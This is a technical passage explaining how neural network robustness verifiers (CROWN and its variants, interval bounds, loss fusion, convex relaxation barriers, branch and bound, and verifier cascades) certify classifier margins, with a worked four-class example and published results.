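Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which uses these lines to bound an output from below by a linear function of the input. CROWN works backward from the output. At each ReLU layer, it replaces units that have positive coefficients with their lower lines and units that have negative coefficients with their upper lines, so that the result stays below the true output. It then substitutes in the preceding linear layer, collects like terms, and repeats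 until the bound depends only on the input.

For A − C in the example, both hidden units have negative coefficients. Their upper lines are h₁ ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x and h₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x, and so

$$1.5 - h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 1.5 - (0.5 + 0.5x) - (0.5 - 0.5x) = 0.5.$$

The terms in x cancel, and the bound equals the exact smallest margin. Intervals gave −0.5 here because they allow h₁ and h₂ to reach their maxima together, which the lines rule out.

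The direction of the calculation matters once there are several hidden layers. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which extends the method to networks of almost any structure, gives a small example with two hidden layers. The output is −2·ReLU(v₁) + ReLU(v₂), where v₁ = 4r₁ − 2r₂ and v₂ = 2r₁ + r₂, and r₁ and r₂ are ReLUs in the first layer. Intervals give a lower bound of −56, and so does a forward calculation, which finds separate lines for v₁ and v₂ and combines them afterwards. A backward calculation uses the range of v₁ (from −36 to 28) and the fact that v₂ is never negative to replace the output with the lower bound −0.875v₁ − 31.5 + v₂. In terms of the first layer, this is −1.5r₁ + 2.75r₂ − 31.5. The r₁ terms partly cancel, since v₁ contributes −3.5r₁ and v₂ contributes +2r₁. The last substitution, with lower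 slopes of zero, gives a bound of −42. The forward bound is looser because it bounds v₁ and v₂ separately and lets each have its own worst case, which is the same mistake as subtracting separate score bounds.

### The final step

The backward pass ends with a statement of the form "the margin is at least a·x + b for every x in the perturbation set". The lowest value of a linear function on a norm ball has a closed formula, so no search is necessary. If the set contains all inputs within distance ε of x₀ in the ℓp norm, then

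$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon} (a\cdot x + b) \;=\; a\cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon\,\|a\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The norm ‖a‖q is called the dual norm. For a limit on each pixel (ℓ∞), it is the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the earlier two-pixel calculation. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ1 is the largest absolute coefficient.

The formula allows pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no real image has. The bound is still sound because it covers every valid input, but the extra inputs make it looser than necessary. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh note that respecting the valid range typically improves verified error on MNIST by 1–2%. The shape of the perturbation set affects the method only in this step, so other sets need only a different way to minimise a linear function. For text in which an attacker may replace a few words with synonyms, Xu,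 Shi and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds up the worst choice one word at a time.

### Choosing the lower slope

The pair A and D shows what the choice of α does. The margin is 0.1 − h₁ + h₃. The negative coefficient of h₁ calls for its upper line, 0.5 + 0.5x, and the positive coefficient of h₃ calls for its lower line, α(x + 0.5). Together they give

$$A - D \;\ge\; -0.4 + 0.5\alpha + (\alpha - 0.5)\,x,$$

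and the final step, with x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, turns this into −0.4 + 0.5α − |α − 0.5|.

| Slope α of the lower line for h₃ | Bound on A − D |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 0.75 | −0.275 |
| 1 | −0.4 |

The original CROWN chooses α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For h₃, u is 1.5 and |l| is 0.5, so CROWN chooses α = 1 and gets a lower bound of −0.4. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gives both lines the same slope, which is 0.75 for h₃. It gets −0.275, a better bound for this pair. Minimising the area is sensible when nothing is known about the margin, but it doesn't guarantee the best bound on a particular margin.

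On real networks the area rule usually helps. Zhang, Weng and colleagues computed certified radii for 100 images with both Fast-Lin and CROWN. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 units per layer, the average ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, a gain of 26%, while the time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds. Both radii are far below 1/255 ≈ 0.0039, the smallest possible change to a pixel in an 8-bit image. They are also pairwise radii, since each image was tested against one randomly chosen rival class, so the class-versus-all radii can be no larger. Finding a radius requires a binary search over ε, because the lines change with ε.

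Because every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, a program can also search for the best ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do this by gradient ascent, the kind of procedure used to train networks, adjusting the slopes in small steps that raise the lower bound. This optimised form is now called α-CROWN. If the search stops early, the bound may be looser but is still sound. In the example, α-CROWN would find α = 0.5 and the bound −0.15.

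If the hidden units' ranges are fixed, CROWN with the best slopes gives the same bound as an LP verifier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Beta-CROWN* that plain CROWN can be a few orders of magnitude faster than an LP verifier, which is hard to run in parallel on graphics processors. Optimised CROWN can also give a tighter bound than an LP verifier, because it can tune the slopes used to compute the hidden units' ranges at the same time, whereas an LP verifier takes those ranges as given.

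Neither advantage is enough to certify the margin against D. The example has one hidden layer, so the ranges of the ReLUs' inputs are already exact and tuning can't narrow them. The LP verifier also gives a lower bound of −0.15. Its worst case is x = −0.5 with h₃ = 0 and h₁ = 0.25, where D outscores the true class. This combination satisfies all the relaxation's linear constraints, but in the real network h₁ is 0 at x = −0.5. Splitting the problem at x = 0, where h₁ changes state, would exclude it.

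| How the verifier bounds A's margin | Over B | Over C | Over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, separate scores subtracted | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Intervals, merged last layer | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Best lines, separate scores subtracted | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Best lines, merged last layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Exact smallest margin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In the third row, the best slopes give A's exact minimum and each rival's exact maximum, but subtracting these values still certifies none of the pairs. For B, intervals, which take little computation, do better on the merged layer than the tighter method does without merging. The main text of the CROWN paper nevertheless subtracts separate score bounds, and a footnote gives merging as an improvement that Fast-Lin already used. Merging has since become routine. For instance, *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*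 (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) builds it into the definition of the margin bound.

The class-versus-all result is the lowest entry in a row, so even the best method here returns "unknown" for A, even though it certifies two of the three pairwise margins.

Linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds. If the rule sets the lower slope for h₁ to 1, the lower bound on A's score, 2 + h₁, becomes 2 + x, which falls to 1 at the left end of x's range, while intervals give 2. Xu, Shi and colleagues point out that a lower slope of 0 avoids this and makes the relaxation provably tighter than the interval one, though the gain on a given margin can be zero, as with the bound of −0.9 for D.

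### What more classes cost

A class-versus-all certificate needs K − 1 rows, one per rival, but the rivals share most of the network. The ranges of the hidden units don't depend on the last layer, so the verifier computes them once for all pairs, along with the upper lines, which follow from those ranges. It must propagate each rival's row of coefficients back through all the layers separately. The signs in that row determine which line the verifier uses for each unit. In the example, the row for C doesn't involve h₃, while the row for D uses the lower line of h₃.

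Optimised slopes are also specific to one rival. Add a fifth class to the example, E = 1.8 + h₁ − h₃, so that A − E is 0.2 + h₃. The best lower slope for h₃ is now 0, which gives the exact bound 0.2 and certifies the pair. With a slope of 0.5, which is best for D, the bound on A − E is −0.05, too low to certify the pair. A verifier that tuned one set of slopes for all rivals would have to compromise between them. Hidden ranges tuned for one margin likewise remain valid for every other margin, but may not be the best choice there.

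How much computation the K − 1 rows add depends on where the hidden ranges come from. Full CROWN also sends back a row for each hidden unit, so in a network with thousands of hidden units and ten classes, nine more rows add little. Li and colleagues list the computation for interval propagation as growing with the square of the layer width, and that for the linear methods with its cube. CROWN-IBP, a popular compromise, takes the hidden ranges from intervals and sends back only the rows for the margins, which then account for nearly all of the computation. If an ordinary pass through the network takes time r, CROWN-IBP takes time proportional to Kr.

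Song and colleagues' protocol lets the owner of a network and the owner of an image compute a margin bound together without showing each other the weights or the image. The image's owner chooses the two classes and encodes them as the row of 1, −1 and zeros, which hides the choice from the network's owner. The protocol returns the bound for that one pair, so a class-versus-all certificate requires a separate bound for every rival class.

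### Training with bounds

The growth in computation with K matters most in certified training, where the program must repeatedly bound the margins of every training image. Intervals are attractive here because they take so little computation. Gowal and colleagues report that training a small network with intervals takes 3.5 seconds per pass through MNIST, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a later, scaled-up version of Wong and Kolter's method.

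Loose interval bounds matter less than one would expect because the training shapes the network to suit them. For an MNIST network trained this way, intervals alone proved an error of at most 8.21% at ε = 0.3. A search based on an exact solver took far more computation and only lowered this bound to 8.05%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the solver-based search gave 49.98%.

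At the start of training, interval bounds are so loose that the network learns nothing useful from them. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by raising ε slowly from zero. Without that schedule, their MNIST networks at ε = 0.4 never exceeded 11.35% accuracy, about the level of guessing. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes another remedy, taken from the work on CROWN-IBP, in which the loss early in training uses a weighted average of the interval bound and the CROWN-IBP bound. Both are lower bounds on the margin, so their weighted average is too.

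### One loss instead of K − 1 margins

With 200 or 1,000 classes, even CROWN-IBP becomes too expensive for training. Xu, Shi and colleagues avoid the factor K with a technique they call loss fusion. It starts from cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the true class. In terms of the margins it is

$$L = \log S, \qquad S = 1 + \sum_{j\ne c} e^{-m_j}.$$

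The loss falls when any margin rises, so the standard approach computes a lower bound on each margin and substitutes these bounds into the loss formula to get an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Loss fusion instead treats the exponentials and their sum S as further layers of the network, which makes S the only output. The backward pass then carries one row of coefficients instead of K − 1, which reduces the time from order Kr to order r, the same order as an ordinary pass. Like the ReLUs, the exponentials need linear upper bounds. For each exponential, this bound is the straight line joining the endpoints of its graph over the range of its margin.

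Xu, Shi and colleagues prove that the fused bound is at least as tight as the standard one if both start from the same ranges for the margins. In the fast version, those ranges come from intervals, since computing them with linear bounds would bring back the factor K. The theorem then guarantees that fusion is no worse than interval training, but not that it is as good as K − 1 separate linear bounds.

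In the four-class example, the true worst-case loss for class A is 1.14, at x = −1. With lower slopes of zero, which Xu, Shi and colleagues suggest for fusion, the upper bound on the loss is 1.54 from separate linear bounds on the margins, 1.61 from loss fusion and 1.74 from intervals, which is the expected order. Fusion gives a looser bound than the separate linear bounds because it bounds each exponential with a line. The linear method gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin A − C. At that margin $e^{-m}$ is 0.61, but the line over the interval range from −0.5 to 1.5 has the value 0.94.

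A bound on the combined loss is also a poor certificate. If S stays below 2, then every $e^{-m_j}$ is below 1 and every margin is positive, so a worst-case loss under log 2 ≈ 0.69 certifies the class against all others. But a robust class can have a higher loss. Class A in the example is robust with a worst-case loss of 1.14, so even the tightest bound on this loss couldn't certify it. The combined loss also doesn't show which rival class is responsible for a high value. Fusion is therefore useful for training, but certifying the finished network still requires the separate margins.

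What fusion buys is time and memory. Xu, Shi and colleagues measured the seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training set on four graphics cards, with the same batch size throughout:

| Network | Ordinary training | Intervals | Linear bounds, separate margins | Linear bounds, loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-layer convolutional | 11.9 | 22.2 | 56.1 | 33.4 |
| ResNeXt | 14.8 | 32.4 | 132.7 | 55.8 |
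| WideResNet | 19.4 | 43.7 | out of memory | 74.8 |
| DenseNet | 22.1 | 54.4 | out of memory | 90.8 |

For ResNeXt, fusion also cut memory use from 43.7 to 18.6 gigabytes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training with separate margins ran out of memory on all four designs, while training with fusion took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training.

Fusion moderately improves provable robustness over intervals. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it reduced the seven-layer network's verified error from 69.56% to 66.62%, and its error on unaltered images from 57.95% to 53.71%. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, verified error fell by between 0.65 and 1.43 percentage points, depending on the design. The published CROWN-IBP result on CIFAR-10, with a separate bound for each margin, was 66.94%. Fusion therefore seems to lose little compared with bounding each margin separately, although the networks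 differed and the comparison can't isolate fusion's effect.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, Xu, Shi and colleagues' network had a verified error of 91.27% at ε = 1/255, compared with 93.87% for Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained network. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have a verified error of 99.9%. Most of the verified error of Xu, Shi and colleagues' network comes from ordinary mistakes, since it misclassifies 83.77% of the unaltered images.

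## What can a sound verifier fail to prove, and what does exhaustive search add?

A sound verifier can fail to prove that an input is robust even when it is. The verifier works with a relaxation, which includes outputs that the real network never produces, and some of those outputs may put a rival class ahead. Exhaustive search removes these false outputs by splitting the problem into cases until each one is simple enough to settle. Given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but each additional ReLU can double the number of cases.

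### Where "unknown" comes from

In the four-class example, the verifier returns "unknown" when comparing A with D. The best linear lower bound on A's margin over D is −0.15, so the verifier can't prove that A always scores higher, although the true margin never falls below 0.1. Running the network on the relaxation's worst input, x = −0.5, doesn't produce a counterexample either, because A scores 2 there and D scores 1.9.

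*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) discusses how such errors build up. Every unstable ReLU adds some looseness, which compounds with depth because the verifier uses the ranges of earlier layers to compute those of later ones. The verifier also loses some of the correlation between units in the same layer because it relaxes each ReLU over its own range.

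### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many relaxations, but a gap remained between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. Salman and colleagues examined whether a tighter relaxation could close it. They showed that most existing methods, including CROWN and Wong and Kolter's, belong to one family, which replaces each non-linear unit separately with convex constraints. For a ReLU, the tightest such constraints form the triangle described earlier. Some methods in the family work instead with the dual problem, an optimisation problem whose solutions give lower bounds on the original one. Salman and colleagues proved that the best dual bound equals the bound from the tightest constraints, so no method in the family can give a better one.

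They then computed that number by solving two linear programs for each hidden unit, to get the tightest lower and upper bounds on its range, and then one for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time. Tuning the slopes, as α-CROWN does, can't improve on this bound, because the linear programs had already tightened the hidden ranges.

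The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The PGD attack takes repeated small gradient steps. The exact solver had a one-hour limit, so two rows give only a range for the true worst-case error.

| Training and ε | Error found by attack | True error, from exact solver | Limit proved by best relaxation | Limit proved by Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
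| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the second row, the best relaxation improves on the fast method by about ten percentage points, but it still fails to certify at least 27% of the test images that the exact solver proved robust. The solver ran out of time on some other images. For networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, the exact solver finished every case, and the relaxation comes within three percentage points of the exact result.

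Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the distances at which the attack succeeded. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's distance was 1.5 to 5 times the best certified radius. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. These figures are medians over only ten images per data set, and a stronger attack might have succeeded at smaller distances, which would have narrowed the gap. The exact solver's results are better evidence that the relaxation causes the gap.

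The barrier limits what a verifier in this family can prove about a given network, but researchers can still train networks on which loose bounds work well, as Gowal and colleagues did with interval bounds.

### Looking at several units together

The example suggests that constraints linking ReLUs can get past the barrier. Since h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₃ = ReLU(x + 0.5), we know that h₃ ≥ h₁. The margin of A over D is 0.1 − h₁ + h₃, so it is at least 0.1, and this bound is exact. The triangle relaxation doesn't imply h₃ ≥ h₁, because none of its constraints connects two ReLUs. Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints of this kind.

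*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced another way past the limits of Salman and colleagues' family of methods, while still treating one ReLU at a time. Its constraints connect a ReLU's output to the individual values that feed into it, not only to their weighted sum. A fast algorithm built on these constraints proved more than the strongest possible method in that family.

The maximum of two numbers shows why the separate values help. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. A small network can compute their maximum as

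$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

For x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, the maximum can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1, so the line bounding it from above is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. Adding x₂ gives 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + 1), which can reach 1.5, although the maximum never exceeds 1. A verifier that also keeps track of x₂ can use the bound ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ to this gives exactly 1. This calculation comes from *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024).

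Mao and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, so rewriting the network doesn't help. This matters for class-versus-all certificates because the strongest rival's score is itself a maximum. In the same line of work, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) found that every convex piecewise linear function of a single input can be computed by a network for which the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds. With multi-neuron relaxations, this extends to every piecewise linear function of a single input.

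### Why no convex relaxation is enough

Mao and colleagues proved that multi-neuron relaxations have a barrier too. Their smallest example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with two ReLUs,

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

Either unit can reach 2 while the other is 0, but when both are positive their sum is at most 1. Later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The true minimum of this output is 1, because no input brings both units close to 1 at the same time.

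A convex set that contains two points also contains the line segment between them. Any convex description of the first layer must include (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it also includes their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. Even a relaxation that uses the tightest convex description of each layer separately includes this false point, and no constraint on the later layers can remove it. If a margin equalled this output minus 0.5, it would always be at least 0.5 in the real network, but the relaxation could not prove a lower bound above −0.5. Scaling up the last layer's weights can make this gap arbitrarily large.

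Relaxing several layers jointly helps on this network, but not in general. Suppose a verifier perfectly relaxes any block of consecutive layers up to 90% of the network's depth. Between the two halves of the example, Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. The padded network computes the same function, but no block the verifier can relax is long enough to connect the two halves. The same argument works for every fixed share below 100%, and the result extends to sigmoid and tanh, two smooth alternatives to the ReLU. All of the paper's proofs have a version in Lean, a computer proof checker.

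These theorems show that every convex relaxation fails badly on some network, but they don't show that it fails on most networks. They also require more than one hidden layer. With a single hidden layer, as in the four-class example, a perfect relaxation of that layer gives exact margins, because each margin is a linear function of the layer's outputs.

Mao and colleagues also prove that for every ReLU network there is another that computes the same outputs on the perturbation set and for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. Their construction clips the outputs to their exact minimum and maximum, so building it requires already knowing those values. In practice, a verifier therefore has to use relaxation within a search.

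### What NP-completeness says

Exact verification means deciding whether the perturbation set contains an input at which some rival class wins. Katz and colleagues proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A counterexample is quick to check, and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated efficiently into a question about a ReLU network. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore settle every case in time polynomial in the network's size. K classes require only K − 1 such questions, one per rival, so the number of classes isn't the source of the difficulty.

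NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and the time exact verification takes in practice can depend on how the network was trained. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the exact solver finished every case on some networks but ran out of time on others that had the same layers but were trained differently.

Small random changes to a network's parameters do not make ReLU verification easy, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026). By contrast, some problems are hard only on finely tuned instances. The simplex algorithm, for example, can take exponential time on contrived linear programs, but usually takes polynomial time after small random changes to their numbers.

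Researchers have also tried to establish how much time verification needs, and some of their results have just lost their basis. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part "or" clauses can be true. The hypothesis said that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a faster algorithm with a proof in Lean. Its running time, as given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, is a polynomial factor times

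$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also formalised in Lean.

One affected result, from *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), concerns deciding whether a ReLU network with ℓ layers and d inputs can produce a positive output. A known algorithm takes time of about $N^{(\ell-1)d}$, where N is the length of the network's description in bits. Assuming ETH, the paper proved that no algorithm could bring the exponent below the order of (ℓ + d)². The known algorithm still works, but this lower bound is no longer supported, so we no longer know whether a faster one exists.

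NP-completeness never depended on ETH, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are still far from polynomial. They also don't help anyone running a verifier today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate that its algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a limit beyond the size of any formula a computer could store.

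### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU network exactly. Each unstable ReLU, with input z between l and u and output h, gets a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

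The constraints force h to equal z when δ = 1 and to equal 0 when δ = 0. Minimising a pairwise margin under these constraints gives its exact smallest value over the perturbation set.

If δ may also take fractional values, the four constraints describe the same triangle as before. The false worst case in the example, with x = −0.5 and h₁ = 0.25, corresponds to δ = 0.25, where the ReLU is neither off nor on. A general-purpose solver starts by solving this fractional problem. If the solution contains a fractional δ, the solver fixes that δ at 0 in one copy of the problem and at 1 in another, and continues with both.

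Tight ranges l and u greatly reduce the work. They show that more ReLUs are stable, and a stable ReLU needs no switch. They also shrink the triangles of the remaining ReLUs. However, computing tight ranges can take a separate optimisation for each unit.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers designed for neural networks follow the same plan, but often replace the general-purpose solver with faster bounds such as CROWN's. For each case, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that case is proved. If the verifier finds an input where the rival class scores higher, the whole search ends with that input as a counterexample. Otherwise it chooses an unstable ReLU and splits the case into two, one where the ReLU's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. In each half that ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. This method is called branch and bound,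 and its cases form a tree with the original problem at the root.

In the example, one split is enough. The unit h₁ changes state at x = 0:

| Case | What is known | Lower bound on A − D = 0.1 − h₁ + h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | h₁ and h₃ unstable | −0.15 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | h₁ = 0, h₃ ≥ 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | h₁ = x, h₃ = x + 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both halves have positive bounds, so A beats D on the whole interval. The linear bounds had already certified A against B and C, each with a margin of 0.5, so A now has its class-versus-all certificate. The verifier needed only two cases, although three ReLUs can in principle have eight combinations of states. In the left half, it proved that A beats D while h₃ was still unstable.

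A split doesn't guarantee a good bound. In the left half, CROWN's original rule would give the lower line of h₃ a slope of 1, and the bound would be −0.4 instead of 0.1. The verifier would then need either a better slope or another split.

Splitting on h₃ first, at x = −0.5, shows what else matters. To the left of −0.5 both h₁ and h₃ are 0, and the margin is 0.1. To the right, h₃ equals x + 0.5, and the old upper line for h₁ gives a bound of 0.1 + 0.5x. Minimising this over the original interval gives −0.4, because the calculation still includes x = −1, which belongs to the other half. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN deals with this by subtracting a multiple β ≥ 0 of the quantity that the split makes non-negative, here x + 0.5. The result is still a sound lower bound within the half. With β = 0.5 it becomes

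$$0.1 + 0.5x - 0.5(x + 0.5) = -0.15.$$

This bound accounts for the split but is still negative. If the verifier also recomputes the range of h₁'s input, which now runs only from −0.5 to 1, the upper line of h₁ becomes tighter and the bound rises to 0.1. This extra calculation in each case avoids further splits.

After enough splits, every ReLU is linear in each remaining case, and an exact linear solver can settle it. This makes the search complete, but n unstable ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ cases, so much of the research aims to settle cases before every ReLU has been split. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes developers' descriptions of the competing tools. α,β-CROWN combines β-CROWN with cutting planes, extra inequalities that remove false solutions, and solves some smaller networks by mixed-integer programming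 with ranges from α-CROWN. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records why a combination of states failed so that the search can avoid repeating it. PyRAT splits the input region for small problems and the ReLUs for larger networks. Splitting inputs is less promising for images, because halving the range of one pixel among hundreds changes little.

A tighter relaxation at each case should reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst branching order, branch and bound never needs more cases with the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation. They also construct a network on which the multi-neuron relaxation needs exponentially fewer cases than DeepPoly, a method close to CROWN. They count the cases needed to find the exact minimum and maximum outputs, and they assume that the single-neuron search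 continues until every ReLU is stable. A robustness verifier can stop as soon as a bound is positive, as in the left half of the example, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. Multi-neuron relaxations also take much more computation per case.

### One query or K − 1?

Class-versus-all and pairwise certificates are equivalent, so the verification problem can be posed in different ways. The most direct is to run one query per rival class. Each query has a linear objective, and the search can use splits suited to that rival.

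A mixed-integer program can instead cover all rivals at once by encoding the strongest rival's score. It adds a variable t for this score and a switch βⱼ for each rival, requires exactly one switch to be on, and minimises $s_c - t$ subject to

$$t \le s_j + M(1-\beta_j) \quad \text{for every rival } j.$$

The constant M is large enough that the constraint has no effect when βⱼ = 0. When the switches βⱼ must be integers, the largest possible t is the highest rival score, so the program is exact.

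The encoding can be very loose when the switches are fractional. If two rivals both score 0 and M = 2, setting both switches to one half allows t to reach 1, although no rival scores above 0. Boyer and colleagues' formulation, which multiplies each score by its switch, avoids this error but requires relaxing the products. Computing the maximum with extra ReLUs can also give a loose bound, such as the earlier bound of 1.5 for two numbers between 0 and 1.

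Competitions use a third form, a single query that joins the alternatives with "or". VNN-LIB, the standard format for such queries, describes the counterexample to look for. For an image of a "3", it would state that the input lies in the perturbation set and that "0" scores higher than "3", or "1" scores higher than "3", and so on for all nine other digits. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the property holds if no input satisfies the description. A tool must therefore rule out every alternative, and one that mishandles the "or" can report a false certificate. The format lets a tool split the query into nine searches or handle all the alternatives in one.

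Whether one shared tree or several separate trees is better depends on whether the rivals need splits on the same ReLUs. Suppose each of nine rivals requires splits on two ReLUs, giving four cases per rival. If the same two ReLUs serve all nine, a shared tree has four final cases, and the verifier computes the hidden ranges once in each and uses them for every rival. Separate trees would have 36 final cases in total and repeat much of that work. But if every rival requires a different pair of ReLUs, a shared tree must combine all the splits and could grow to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 final cases, while separate trees still have 36. In the four-class example, the two approaches take about the same work because the verifier settles B and C at the root and only D needs a split.

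### Which rival first?

A verifier that checks rival classes one at a time can stop at the first counterexample, so starting with the rival most likely to provide one saves time. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, order the rivals by a quick linear upper bound on each one's score over the perturbation set. They also discard any rival whose highest possible score is below the predicted class's lowest possible score.

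The four-class example shows why score ranges are a better guide to which rival to try first than the scores at the original input. On the wider interval from −2 to 2, C is the only rival that can beat A, but a verifier that followed the scores at x = 0 would try C last. Ordering the rivals by their highest score on the interval puts C first at 4.5, followed by B at 3.5 and D at 3.4.

Wan and colleagues tested their method on 100 MNIST images with three networks and three existing verifiers, including MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. The table compares MIPVerify's usual single query with the new procedure on a network with two hidden layers of 24 units. Times for the new procedure include ordering. The network classified 99 of the images correctly, and ε is apparently on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

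| ε | Images proved robust | One query for all rivals | One query per rival, filtered and ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 84.2 s | 2.3 s |
| 3 | 93 | 275.5 s | 71.0 s |
| 5 | 85 | 526.8 s | 348.5 s |
| 11 | 19 | 1,217.5 s | 1,211.3 s |

At ε = 1 the new procedure is 36 times faster. Most of the gain must come from discarding rivals and using simpler queries, because the order of the rivals can hardly matter here. Only three correctly classified images had a counterexample, and on a robust image the verifier has to deal with every rival whatever the order. At ε = 11, where 80 images had counterexamples and a good order should help most, the procedure saved only 0.5% of the time.

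DeepZ, an incomplete verifier in the same study, provides a cleaner test of filtering because it never returns a counterexample, so the order of the checks can't make it stop early. On a network with two layers of 100 units, it still ran 93% faster at ε = 1, but about 5% slower at ε = 11, when the quick bounds could presumably discard few rivals. Wan and colleagues didn't compare their order with a random one, so the experiment is stronger evidence for filtering than for ordering.

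The third verifier, Neurify, stops after a fixed number of refinement steps. With separate queries, it proved 49 images robust at ε = 7 on the smallest network, compared with 44 without them. On the larger networks, separate queries added at most two images and often took longer. When the search is limited, the way the query is posed can therefore affect certified accuracy as well as running time.

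The filter is weaker than it could be because it compares separate score ranges. In the original example on [−1, 1], it would discard none of A's rivals, while linear bounds on the margins would discard both B and C.

### Cheap verifiers first

One valid proof is enough to certify an image, so a verifier can try a fast method first and use slower methods only on the images the fast one fails to certify. This cascade certifies every image that at least one of its methods certifies, and it is sound if all of its methods are sound.

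In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) combined Wong and Kolter's linear method with a semidefinite relaxation. The relaxation also has variables for products of unit values, and it is usually tighter but much slower. On a network with 500 hidden units, the semidefinite method took about 35 minutes per rival class. They tested two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, one trained with a semidefinite bound and the other with Wong and Kolter's method.

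| Method | Semidefinite-trained: certified | Minutes per image | Linear-trained: certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 42% | not reported | 82% | not reported |
| Semidefinite only | 88% | 329 | 88% | 329 |
| Cascade | 88% | 191 | 88% | 59 |
| Cascade with stepwise constraints | 88% | 134 | 88% | 42 |
| The same, with low-value steps skipped | 88% | 111 | 88% | 35 |

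The plain cascade cuts running time by the share of images that the linear method certifies, which is 42% on the first network and 82% on the second. The linear method's running time seems to be counted as zero, which is reasonable next to hours of semidefinite programming. The stepwise versions apply the same idea within the semidefinite method by leaving out some of its constraints at first and adding them only if the proof fails.

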